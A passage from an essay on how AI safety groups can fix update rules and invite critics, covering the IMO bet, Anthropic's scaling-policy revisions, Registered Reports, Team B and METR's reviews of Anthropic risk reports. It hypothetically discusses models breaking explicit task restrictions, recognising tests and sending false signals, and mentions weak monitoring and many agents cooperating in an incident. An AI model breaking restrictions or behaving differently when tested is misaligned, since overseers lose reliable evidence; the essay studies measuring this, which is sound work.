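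Good signposts are hard to find because they have to be both unambiguous and genuine. In one of the Army's scenarios, the United Nations became the world's policeman, and Dewar and colleagues point out that even a series of UN interventions wouldn't clearly show this shift. They also warn that opponents may send false signals. An AI model that detects a test may do the same.

Dewar and colleagues leave the weighing of instances for and against to judgement, whereas an update rule would specify how much a signpost should change anyone's view. They also admit that nothing in the short term can prove that a planning method works, and suggest judging it by whether planners find it useful. That is a weak test, because people can like a method that doesn't help them.

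### A rule for one premise

Many people expect misalignment to grow with capability. Two rival hypotheses about the next several generations of models are:

- Growing: training and oversight will fall behind, so serious misbehaviour will become more common as models improve.
- Keeping pace: training and oversight will keep up, so serious misbehaviour will stay as rare as it is now or become rarer.

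An evaluator could test these with 2,000 long tasks taken from real office and programming work, each containing an explicit restriction that gets in the way. Suppose today's best model breaks the restriction in 40 of them, or 2%. The evaluator keeps the tasks secret and gives them to the best model available a year later. Before that, people who hold each view say how likely they think each result is. With invented figures, their answers might be:

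| Result after a year | If growing | If keeping pace | Likelihood ratio for growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate at least doubles | 50% | 10% | 5 |
| Anything in between | 35% | 40% | 0.9 |
| The rate falls by at least half | 15% | 50% | 0.3 |

Each side should fill in its own column, because a critic who filled in both could make the rival view predict whatever seemed least likely. The ratios then determine how far anyone should move, wherever they start:

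| Starting belief that misalignment grows | After a doubling | After a result in between | After a halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 56% | 18% | 7% |
| 50% | 83% | 47% | 23% |
| 80% | 95% | 78% | 55% |

The table also lets people object while it is still easy to do so. Someone who starts at 80% and can't imagine dropping to 55% after a halving doesn't really accept the 0.3, and should say so before the test.

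With only 200 tasks, a model with the same violation rate as the old one would be expected to commit four violations, but would commit two or fewer nearly a quarter of the time by luck. With 2,000 tasks, luck would almost never halve the number of violations.

The new model may also recognise the tasks as tests, so the rule needs a second set of probabilities in case this happens often. A halving might then have a probability of 40% if misalignment is growing and 50% if it isn't. That ratio of 0.8 would lower a 50% credence that misalignment is growing only to 44%. A doubling might have probabilities of 20% and 8%, which would still raise the credence from 50% to 71%.

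An organisation that starts at 50% could write the rule like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Observation | Tasks, out of 2,000, in which a named company's best public model breaks an explicit restriction |
| Date | One year after the first measurement |
| Threshold | At least 80 violations or at most 20, compared with 40 at the start |
| Size of the change | Multiply the odds that misalignment is growing by 5, 0.3 or, in between, 0.9. Use the second set of figures if the model recognises more than a fifth of the tasks as tests |
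| Judge | An outside evaluator who doesn't know which model produced which record |
| Consequence | Above 75%, move a fifth of the research budget to containing models that misbehave. Below 25%, close one of the programmes that assume growth |

The organisation's managers can change the last row if money runs short, and the row about belief will still apply.

### The olympiad bet

The best-known attempt at such a rule in AI safety concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for secondary-school students. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about how suddenly AI will advance, and in November 2021 they looked for an event to which they assigned different odds. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records the odds they gave. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, provided that its developers had built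 it before the contest and it kept to the time limits. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

Gold was thus twice as likely on Yudkowsky's figure as on Christiano's. Someone who had trusted the two men equally should trust Yudkowsky two to one after a gold, or 67% to 33%. Without a gold, the ratio would have been 92 to 84 in Christiano's favour, which would raise trust in him from 50% to only about 52%. Christiano would have needed nearly eight such wins to gain as much credit as Yudkowsky could from one. Yudkowsky would still need four independent wins to reach 16 to one.

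One commenter thought that even a ratio of two to one was far too much, since neither man had spent much effort on the question, and suggested about 1.05. Christiano largely agreed and moved the advice about doubling Yudkowsky's weight to a footnote. He explained that the bet compared two people's quick guesses about a mathematics contest, whereas people really want to know whose broader picture of AI is right.

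Christiano also wrote down how a gold would change his other beliefs. It might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very sudden jump in capability, from 30% to 50%. These changes imply likelihood ratios of 2 and 2.3. They also commit him to lowering both probabilities slightly if there is no gold, to about 24% and 28% if he gave gold an 8% chance.

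In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the olympiad's six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, the threshold for gold. According to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), the olympiad certified only Google's result, because OpenAI hadn't entered. Neither system solved the sixth and hardest problem, which Christiano had given AI a 4% chance of solving.

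The terms had needed some clarification by then, because Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing "by end of 2025", whereas Christiano's version required an AI built before the contest. Christiano would have given 10% on the looser reading, which would have cut the ratio between their forecasts from 2 to 1.6. Before the 2025 contest, he explained on the page of a prediction market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, how he would judge the result. There would be no partial credit, and developers couldn't adjust the system after seeing the problems or make a hundred attempts and report the best one. He later confirmed that an AI had won gold, and the market closed in December.

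Christiano had already said that his first reaction in 2021, that gold by 2025 was out of reach, was a classic case of overestimating how hard tasks in one's own field are for a machine. He thought this bias and a wish to be consistent had lowered his final odds, but he put more weight on AI's progress in mathematics since then, which had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. Yudkowsky had stressed in 2022 that he proposed the olympiad only after naming several events he thought likelier on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. He didn't write a list of planned updates to match Christiano's, so the bet committed him to very little if he lost.

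By the time the result came in, the promised figures were out of date. Mowshowitz observed in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) that many people already put the chance of transformative AI by 2040 far above 40%. A rule meant to last for years should therefore fix the ratio rather than the final probability. Someone who had already reached 60% for other reasons would multiply the odds by 2 and go to 75%. The ratio can also become outdated. After Google's system won silver in 2024, a gold a year later was less surprising on either view. One commenter on Christiano's post admitted losing track of which models of the world had produced the disagreement.

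The gold was also less informative than it sounded. Before the contest, Epoch AI had published *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* to separate results that would produce excitement from results that would reveal something new. Its follow-up, *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. The five solved problems were rated 25 or less, and the sixth was rated 50. AI systems had already solved a problem rated 30 that May and one rated 40 the year before, so a medal could depend on which problems the organisers happened to choose. People were impressed that both companies had used general language models, but the bet gave no extra credit for that.

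A smaller bet on the same event, described in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, handled one of the six parts better, because the bettor named Mowshowitz in advance to settle any dispute. Michael Vassar, who took the other side, asked how winning such bets could get people to actually update. One answer is to include the new estimate in the terms of the bet, with a date for publishing it.

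### If-then commitments at Anthropic

AI companies have mostly written rules about how to act. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, from March 2023, described scenarios in which alignment turns out to be easy, moderately hard or practically impossible, and explained the purpose of the company's work in each. It gave no thresholds for deciding which scenario was the real one.

Six months later Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which was much closer to a rule. If a model passed a stated level of capability, for instance in helping people make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards. If the safeguards weren't ready, it would pause development and deployment. People call such promises if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky had worked out the basic idea with METR that year, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies.

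The policy changed what the company did. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer make a good case that its newest model wouldn't help novices with such weapons, so it activated the next level of safeguards, including classifiers that block dangerous requests. Karnofsky (2026), who now works at Anthropic, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company wouldn't have become so good at resisting jailbreaks without something like the policy. He is unsure whether this was worth the effort.

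On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. The new version of its policy separates what the company will do regardless of what its competitors do, such as keeping its existing safeguards, from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic will also publish a list of safety goals and grade itself on them, though it doesn't consider them binding. Every three to six months, it will issue a report on the overall risk from its models.

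Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. The thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were out before the trials finished. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but an ambiguous crossing persuaded hardly anyone. Some of the later safeguards were also more than any single company could achieve. Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

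Karnofsky also describes pressure on Anthropic's judgment of the evidence. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced the company to pause or slow down, which would have hurt it badly and, he thought, done little for the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls, but he led the change and has an interest in defending both its record and the new policy. The pressure he describes is still plausible, because the people who judged the evidence worked for the company that a pause would have hurt.

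He also argues that Anthropic never firmly promised to pause, since the policy had always contained an escape clause, but he accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it had promised. Critics have a good case here. As Williams and Freund recall in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic had described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards, which readers could reasonably take as a promise.

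Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models whose risks are unacceptable. A pause would have been a credible warning because of its cost to the company, and they don't expect a report admitting high risk to have the same effect. They worry that other companies will weaken their own policies without adopting the new reports, and that Anthropic will largely be assessing itself. They first reacted negatively but came to see the change more favourably, partly because they had never thought Anthropic would pause. They would rather a company say honestly what it will do than make a promise it won't keep.

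That is a reasonable preference, but a weaker promise wasn't the only way to make the assessments more honest. Anthropic could have left the judgement about thresholds to outsiders with nothing to lose from a pause. This wouldn't have made the biological tests clearer, but it would have relieved the pressure Karnofsky felt. The company could also have added a rule about belief, such as a promise to publish its estimate of the risk whenever a model passed a given test, whatever it then decided to do. The new risk reports partly do this, and Karnofsky expects them to be more candid because a bad conclusion no longer forces a pause.

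### What happens when a bad result costs nothing

Scientists have used Registered Reports to commit to a plan in advance, which removes most of the penalty for an unwelcome result. Researchers send a journal their hypothesis and methods before they collect any data. If the reviewers approve, the journal promises to publish the study however it turns out. Ordinary preregistration is weaker because researchers post a dated plan, but a journal can still reject the paper if the result is dull.

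Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers and looked at the first hypothesis in each. The data supported it in 96% of the ordinary papers and in 44% of the Registered Reports. If ordinary studies also succeed 44% of the time, and the whole gap comes from unpublished failures, psychologists would have left out about 118 failures for every 100 ordinary papers they published.

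The true number is probably lower. Researchers chose the Registered Report format themselves, perhaps more often for hypotheses they doubted, and many of the reports were replications of earlier findings. Some of the gap may also come from researchers who, in ordinary papers, adjusted their analysis until it supported their hypothesis. But only a very large difference in the hypotheses could explain a gap of 52 percentage points, so binding people in advance probably changes what they report.

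The comparison concerns reports, so it doesn't show that anyone's beliefs changed. But it suggests that an update rule should be kept by an outside party and that researchers' rewards shouldn't depend on the result. The journal holds the plan, so the authors can't quietly rewrite it, and they get their publication whatever they find. A funder in AI safety could offer something similar by promising a team two more years of money whether or not its premise holds up. The team would then lose much less by reporting that it had been wrong.

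### How rules fail

A vague rule usually causes disputes before any result arrives. Traders in the olympiad market argued in early 2025 about whether an AI could qualify by solving the previous year's problems, until Christiano ruled that it couldn't. At Anthropic, some people thought the required level of security meant that even a skilled employee with authorised access couldn't steal a model, while others thought it meant much less. People writing a rule can find such ambiguities by inventing ten possible results, asking a few outsiders to apply the rule to each, and revising the wording if the outsiders disagree.

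Other rules are clear but set a threshold that nobody expects to be met. A sceptic might promise to take AI risk seriously if a model causes a billion-dollar disaster by the end of the year. If that has a probability of 2% on the alarmed view and 1% on the sceptical one, the most likely result by far is no disaster. That result would lower someone's confidence in the alarmed view only from 50% to 49.7%. The sceptic can therefore look open-minded with almost no risk of having to change their mind. Whoever writes the rule can detect this problem at the time by calculating how far the most likely result would move a belief.

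Demands that nobody can meet have a similar effect. Karnofsky found that the threshold for the 2025 safeguards had given people at Anthropic urgency and focus, but the later safeguards were so daunting that people could only gamble desperately or hope not to need them soon. An early sign of such a demand is that the deadline is approaching and nobody has budgeted or scheduled the work.

It is harder to guard against decisive evidence of a kind that nobody foresaw when writing the rule. A rule based on how often single models break restrictions would not have covered the Hugging Face incident, in which hundreds of agents cooperated. The warning sign is that everyone is discussing something the rule doesn't cover. The rule can require the people who wrote it to record how likely any such event was under each hypothesis, within a week of the event and before they see one another's figures. Hindsight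 will distort these estimates, so they deserve less trust than estimates made before the event, but making them is still better than deciding later that one had always expected it.

Organizations that abandon a rule when it becomes burdensome tend to loosen it first. Williams and Freund trace this pattern in Anthropic's escape clause. In 2023 the company could relax its safeguards only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could also do so if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Sixteen months later, an update removed the pause commitment. That update also removed the nearer of two thresholds for AI research, a model able to do all the work of a junior remote researcher, and kept the more distant one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anyone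 who compared the versions in 2024 could have seen that the commitment was getting weaker.

Loosening a rule can be legitimate, because the original may have been a mistake. Karnofsky complains, with some justification, that people treat every revision as dishonourable, which discourages companies from fixing what doesn't work. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through four more versions between February and July. Dated versions at least let outsiders see what changed. A stricter arrangement would let the authors revise a rule at any time, but only for results that nobody has seen yet, while the judge keeps scoring the old version until its date has passed.

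## Having the assumptions attacked by critics

An update rule can only cover doubts that its writers already have. To find others, a group can invite critics to attack its premises. This kind of red-teaming tests the reasoning behind the work rather than the product, which AI companies often test by asking people to make a model misbehave.

The organiser has to decide who will attack, which premise they will attack, how much they will see, and who must answer them. The common methods make these choices differently:

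| Method | Who attacks | What they can see | Who has to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned dissent | A colleague, or a panel the leaders choose | Usually everything | The leaders |
| Adversarial collaboration | People who hold a rival view | The data both sides collect | Both sides |
| Prize | Anyone who enters | What the funder has published | The judges, if they give reasons |
| Outside review | A separate organisation | What the group agrees to share | The group, if it has promised to |

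Critics with more access to a group's work tend to be less independent of it. A colleague can read every internal document but has to keep working with the people they criticise. An outsider is free of that constraint but may not know which assumptions the group actually relies on.

### Assigned dissent

The Catholic Church used to appoint an official, popularly known as the devil's advocate, to argue against each proposed saint. In 1990 the management researcher Charles Schwenk pooled experiments on a secular version, in which someone is assigned to criticise a plan. People who received such a critique generally made better decisions than those who received only an expert's recommendation. These were mostly laboratory experiments, and the participants had nothing invested in the plans.

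In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more original ideas than groups in which someone role-played dissent. Role-played dissent also seemed to make people think of more reasons for the view they already held.

The two findings are compatible, because Schwenk compared role-played critics with no critic and Nemeth compared them with real ones. Bayes' rule suggests one reason why real critics are better. If a competent colleague sincerely rejects a premise, that is some evidence against it even before anyone hears their argument. A role-player would object whether or not the premise was true, so the objection itself has a likelihood ratio of 1 and only the arguments count as evidence. A group should therefore look for a real dissenter first, and may have to look outside, especially if its members joined because they accepted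 the premise.

Having sincere critics isn't enough, as the CIA found in 1976. Critics had accused the agency of underestimating the Soviet Union, and the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let outside panels reassess the secret evidence. The best-known panel, usually called Team B, assessed Soviet strategic aims. The historian Richard Pipes led it, and most of its members already thought the CIA was too relaxed about the Soviet Union.

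Team B concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking military superiority and that the CIA had missed this. As part of its argument, the panel suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed a way of detecting American submarines without using sound, and that the Americans hadn't noticed. It had no evidence of such a deployment, which should have weakened the case for it at least slightly. The panel also expected the Soviets to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the Soviets had fewer than half that number.

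The CIA's critics were right that the agency had underestimated how many missiles the Soviets would build. But people who chose a panel for its conclusions could learn little when it reached them. Bush could have appointed a second panel of people who thought the CIA exaggerated the threat, and asked both panels the same questions. An AI company that invites only sceptics of AI risk to attack its safety plans would repeat the mistake, as would a safety organisation that invites only people more alarmed than its own staff.

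Team B also shows why changing minds is a poor measure of a critique's success. The CIA's official estimate that year was more alarming than earlier ones, so the critics may well have influenced it, but some of their arguments were wrong.

### A test of two theories of consciousness

In one of the largest adversarial collaborations, supporters of two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience agreed on a test before they knew the result.

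According to global neuronal workspace theory, which the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene champions, we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely. The broadcast begins with ignition, a burst of activity that involves the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a system affect one another, and its supporters expect to find consciousness mainly towards the back of the brain.

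Dehaene and Tononi both signed the protocol, which Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published as *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. A consortium of researchers who favoured neither theory ran the experiment. They showed 256 people pictures such as faces and objects for between half a second and a second and a half, and recorded brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors or electrodes inside the skull. The results appeared in Nature in April 2025, in a paper by Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. In simplified form, they were:

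| Question | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what someone sees? | The prefrontal cortex as well as visual areas | Best at the back | Both, but the prefrontal cortex revealed only some features |
| What happens while the picture stays on? | A burst when it appears and another when it disappears | Activity at the back for as long as it lasts | Lasting activity at the back, and little sign of the second burst |
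| Which areas synchronise? | The front with visual areas | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture lasts | Some synchrony between front and back, and no lasting synchrony at the back |

The missing second burst was a serious problem for the workspace theory, because a person's experience changes when a picture disappears. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a later paper on how to measure consciousness, points out that insensitive instruments can't explain the missing burst, because other brain areas responded clearly when the picture disappeared and the same prefrontal sites had responded strongly when it appeared. The missing synchrony was an equally serious problem for integrated information theory, which says that connections between areas produce the experience.

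Neither side gave up its theory. Supporters of integrated information theory counted two of their three predictions as successes and said the results corroborated their overall claim. Supporters of the workspace theory published their own interpretation of the data. The consortium didn't declare a winner. Much as Lakatos did, it counted a failed prediction against a research programme but didn't yet consider the programme refuted.

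The one famous concession concerned the whole field rather than either theory. Christof Koch, who supports integrated information theory, had bet the philosopher David Chalmers in 1998 that scientists would find the brain's signature of consciousness within 25 years. Koch admitted defeat in 2023, and Nautilus' *Inside the big bet on consciousness* links the concession to this experiment. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* describes a low point in relations between the theories' supporters that year, when more than 100 researchers signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience after the first results came out.

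A test can still be worthwhile if neither side yields. Suppose a prediction has a 20% chance of failing if a theory is true and a 60% chance if it is false. A failure then has a likelihood ratio of 3 against the theory. This is what repeated, independent failures should do to an undecided onlooker and to a committed supporter:

| Belief that the theory is true | Onlooker | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
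| Before the test | 50% | 95% |
| After one failure | 25% | 86% |
| After two | 10% | 68% |
| After three | 4% | 41% |

After one failure, the supporter has responded to the evidence exactly as much as the onlooker, and can still honestly say that the theory is probably true. Staying at 95% or refusing another test would be a worse sign. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes the next planned test, a set of experiments on monkeys and mice. Its authors include Koch, Tononi and Lionel Naccache, a leading workspace theorist.

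The consciousness researchers agreed in advance what would count as a pass or a fail, but an update rule must also specify how much each result should change each side's confidence. Each side can also choose predictions whose failure would barely weaken its position. Anyone organising a similar test in AI safety should ask both sides beforehand what probability they would give their premise after each possible result. The adversarial collaboration on AI risk asked for something close to this and hardly changed either side's views, but its best questions were about events that hadn't happened yet. A disagreement about present models, such as how often they hide their plans, would suit this method better.

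### Prizes for criticism

A prize lets a funder hear from critics it has never met. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a charity financed by the owners of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered unusually large ones. It published its probabilities for three claims about AGI, and promised $500,000 to anyone who moved one of them past a stated threshold:

| Claim | Fund's probability | Prize if it fell to | Prize if it rose to |
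|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | No prize |
| Loss of control over AGI ruins humanity's future, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% | 35% |

To win, an essay needed arguments with a likelihood ratio of about 2 to 3.5. The top prize of $1.5 million required moving the estimate for either 2043 or loss of control below 3% or above 75%, which would have taken a ratio of 6 to 17, a lot to ask of one essay. If 15% was a sound estimate of the chance of disaster, the fund should have thought there was at most a 20% chance that anything would ever raise that estimate to 75%, because 20% of 75% is already 15%.

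The FTX Future Fund had published numerical estimates, and critics knew which premises mattered to it. But its staff would judge whether an essay had changed their minds, so they could avoid paying by remaining unpersuaded. As a partial safeguard, they planned to have superforecasters look for good entries the staff had overlooked. Nobody found out how well this would have worked, because FTX collapsed in November 2022, the staff resigned, and the fund never awarded the main prizes.

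Open Philanthropy ran a similar contest in 2023 with $225,000 in prizes. The essays addressed the chance of AGI by 2043 and the chance of catastrophe from losing control of it. Panelists judged them partly by how much the essays changed their beliefs. One of the two first prizes went to Basil Halperin, Trevor Chow and Zachary Mazlish, who argued from interest rates that financial markets don't expect transformative AI soon. The other went to Quintin Pope, who argued that human evolution provides no evidence that AI will make a sudden jump in ability and escape its training.

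Most of the winning essays gave reasons to worry less, so the funder was evidently willing to pay people who disagreed with it. It's harder to tell whether the funder changed its mind, because it doesn't seem to have published the judges' probabilities from before and after they read the essays, though this would have taken almost no effort.

A much broader contest in 2022, for criticism of effective altruism, drew more than 300 entries. The winners included Alex Bates, for work on how the charity evaluator GiveWell calculates cost-effectiveness, and Jennifer Lin, for a review of Ajeya Cotra's well-known forecast of when AI will transform the world. The organisers rewarded good criticism whether or not anyone acted on it, so the number of entries is little evidence of the contest's effect.

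Prizes for criticism can reassure people who fear offending a funder, as some of Cremer and Kemp's reviewers did. But entrants have to persuade judges who mostly accept the premise, so they have reason to attack its details rather than its core. People who think the subject is silly seldom enter. A funder could reach some of them by choosing a few critics and paying them a fixed fee, whatever they conclude.

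### Outside review at Anthropic

Anthropic gives outside reviewers much more access than a contest could. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) breaks its case on misalignment into eight claims, which critics can attack one at a time. One claim is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and another is that their safeguards would probably limit the harm from misalignment the company knows about.

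In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk of catastrophe was probably low. But they thought it was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave much less credit to alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk. Non-public examples also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

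It matters a great deal which reason is correct. With invented figures, suppose that two people both put the risk from today's model at 0.05%:

| | Chance that the model is badly misaligned | Chance that it could then cause a catastrophe | Risk now | Risk if a similar model certainly could |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts alignment | 0.1% | 50% | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| Trusts the model's weakness | 10% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 10% |

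They agree on the overall estimate, but one's reason for it should still hold as models improve, while the other's is getting weaker.

Time may be running out quickly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping to develop them. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outside assessment is especially useful because Anthropic's staff had felt pressure not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold.

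There is some evidence that these reviews have an effect. METR and Anthropic both revised their documents as they exchanged drafts during a 2025 pilot, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), METR examined Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence that had appeared since, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the report and also reviewed the planned changes, but its updated review still found the support for the conclusion inadequate.

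The reviews have changed what Anthropic writes, but they are weak evidence that criticism changes its decisions. In May, October and November, METR agreed that the risk was low, so Anthropic did not have to choose between its plans and METR's judgment. Stronger evidence would come from how Anthropic responds when METR says that a risk is too high.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded publicly to the November findings, saying that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promising a report with the company's own analysis (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He also defended Anthropic's decision to redact most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors go faster. That may be a good reason, but the redactions leave everyone else unable to check the reviewers' work.

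Critics doubt that METR is independent enough. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has a small staff and social ties to Anthropic, which could revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. It is funded by donations and accepts no fees from the companies, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that they give it access to models and free use of them. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that the companies decide how much access METR gets, whereas banks don't decide this for their examiners.

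The terms have improved. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or cut any part of it, though it made no cuts. In the same month it gave six METR staff nearly the same internal access as its own risk team, and it has no veto over the risk analysis they publish (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). METR's willingness to call the company's evidence inadequate also counts against the idea that it only says what Anthropic wants to hear. But Gyges is right that access a company can withdraw gives a reviewer a reason to be gentle, and outsiders can't measure how much difference that makes.

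Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI companies seldom make standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly verify or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to escape human control. So even a reviewer with perfect access and independence would have to rely heavily on judgement. Companies could help by publishing enough of their evidence for an unaffiliated second reviewer to reach a separate judgement.

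### A code for the whole field

Most AI safety research never gets a review like METR's. In July 2026 Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposed a code of eight principles that journals, funders and laboratories could apply to safety research. The most relevant ones ask researchers to:

- commission at least one independent, hostile replication of any major safety claim;
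- publish critics' reports alongside the main paper;
- keep an "uncertainty register", a running list of what they don't know, with probabilities that they update as evidence arrives;
- have people play devil's advocate and label speculation clearly.

Navaie argues for the code with a pilot study of ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim. The 95% confidence interval for the share of papers that cite such a check is 0% to 27.8%. Navaie coded all ten papers alone, but a larger study with two coders is under way.

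The zero is weaker evidence of a lack of replication than it seems, because other teams usually replicate a result after its publication, too late for the original paper to cite them. Many papers would score zero on this measure even in a field with plenty of replication. A fairer test would take papers that are two or three years old and look for later attempts to check them.

An independent check can also confirm a result without testing the premise behind it. Another team could have reproduced the scores for how well sparse autoencoders rebuilt a model's activations, but those scores would still have been a poor guide to whether the tool was useful. Of Navaie's proposals, the uncertainty register comes closest to addressing this, if researchers list their premises in it as well as the error bars on their measurements. When Navaie's code was tried on eight published papers, almost none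 had anything like a register.

The scorers in that trial had an agreement score of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, so people can apply the code fairly consistently. There is no evidence yet that following it makes researchers more accurate or quicker to drop a false premise. The advice about devil's advocates has the most research behind it, and that research favours sincere critics.

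### A procedure for a small group

Sincere dissent and outside review have the best evidence behind them, though in neither case has anyone shown that a research field dropped a false premise sooner because of it. A group of five to ten researchers can combine the two for the price of a few weeks of other people's time:

1. Choose one premise whose failure would end at least one current project, and write it as a single sentence that can be true or false.
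2. Have each member privately record a probability for it, and the probability at which they would stop or change that project. Do the same for a second premise that nobody is going to attack. Someone outside the group keeps the answers.
3. Find two critics who know the subject and sincerely reject the premise or the group's reasons for it. If possible, one should think the group too worried and the other think it too relaxed. People who have left the group are good candidates. Use a devil's advocate only if the search fails.
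4. Pay both critics a fixed fee in advance, show them the internal documents, and let them publish whatever isn't confidential.
5. Ask each critic for a few pages on the single argument that would do most damage if it were right, along with any evidence that would show it to be wrong.
6. Have every member record new probabilities before the group discusses the critics' arguments, so that nobody can simply follow the leader.
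7. Within a month, the person who controls the budget replies in writing to each argument, and states what the group will change or why it will change nothing. The critics then add a paragraph on whether the reply answers them.

The outsider who kept the first answers should ask for new ones six months later. The premise that nobody attacked serves as a rough control. Suppose the group's typical probability falls from 60% to 40% for the attacked premise and from 60% to 50% for the other. The odds have then fallen by a factor of 2.25 for the first and 1.5 for the second. If the year's news affected both about equally, the critics account for a factor of about 1.5, which alone would have taken the group from 60% to 50%. With so few people, this is only weak evidence, but repeating the exercise with other premises would make it more reliable.

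Beliefs can move without affecting the work, so the outsider should also compare the group's projects and staff time with the plan from before the attack. There are four possible results:

| | Work changed | Work didn't change |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs moved | Check that the change matches the written reply | Ask whether anyone passed the probability at which they had said they would stop |
| Beliefs didn't move | Look for another cause, such as money or a departure | Read the critics' last paragraph |

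If the group's beliefs and work both stayed the same, the premise may have survived a good attack. The critics' last paragraph helps show whether it did, since a critic who concedes that the reply was sound is speaking against their own interest. If both critics say the group missed the point, someone who took no part in the exchange should read the arguments and replies, and the group should publish that person's verdict with its next plan.
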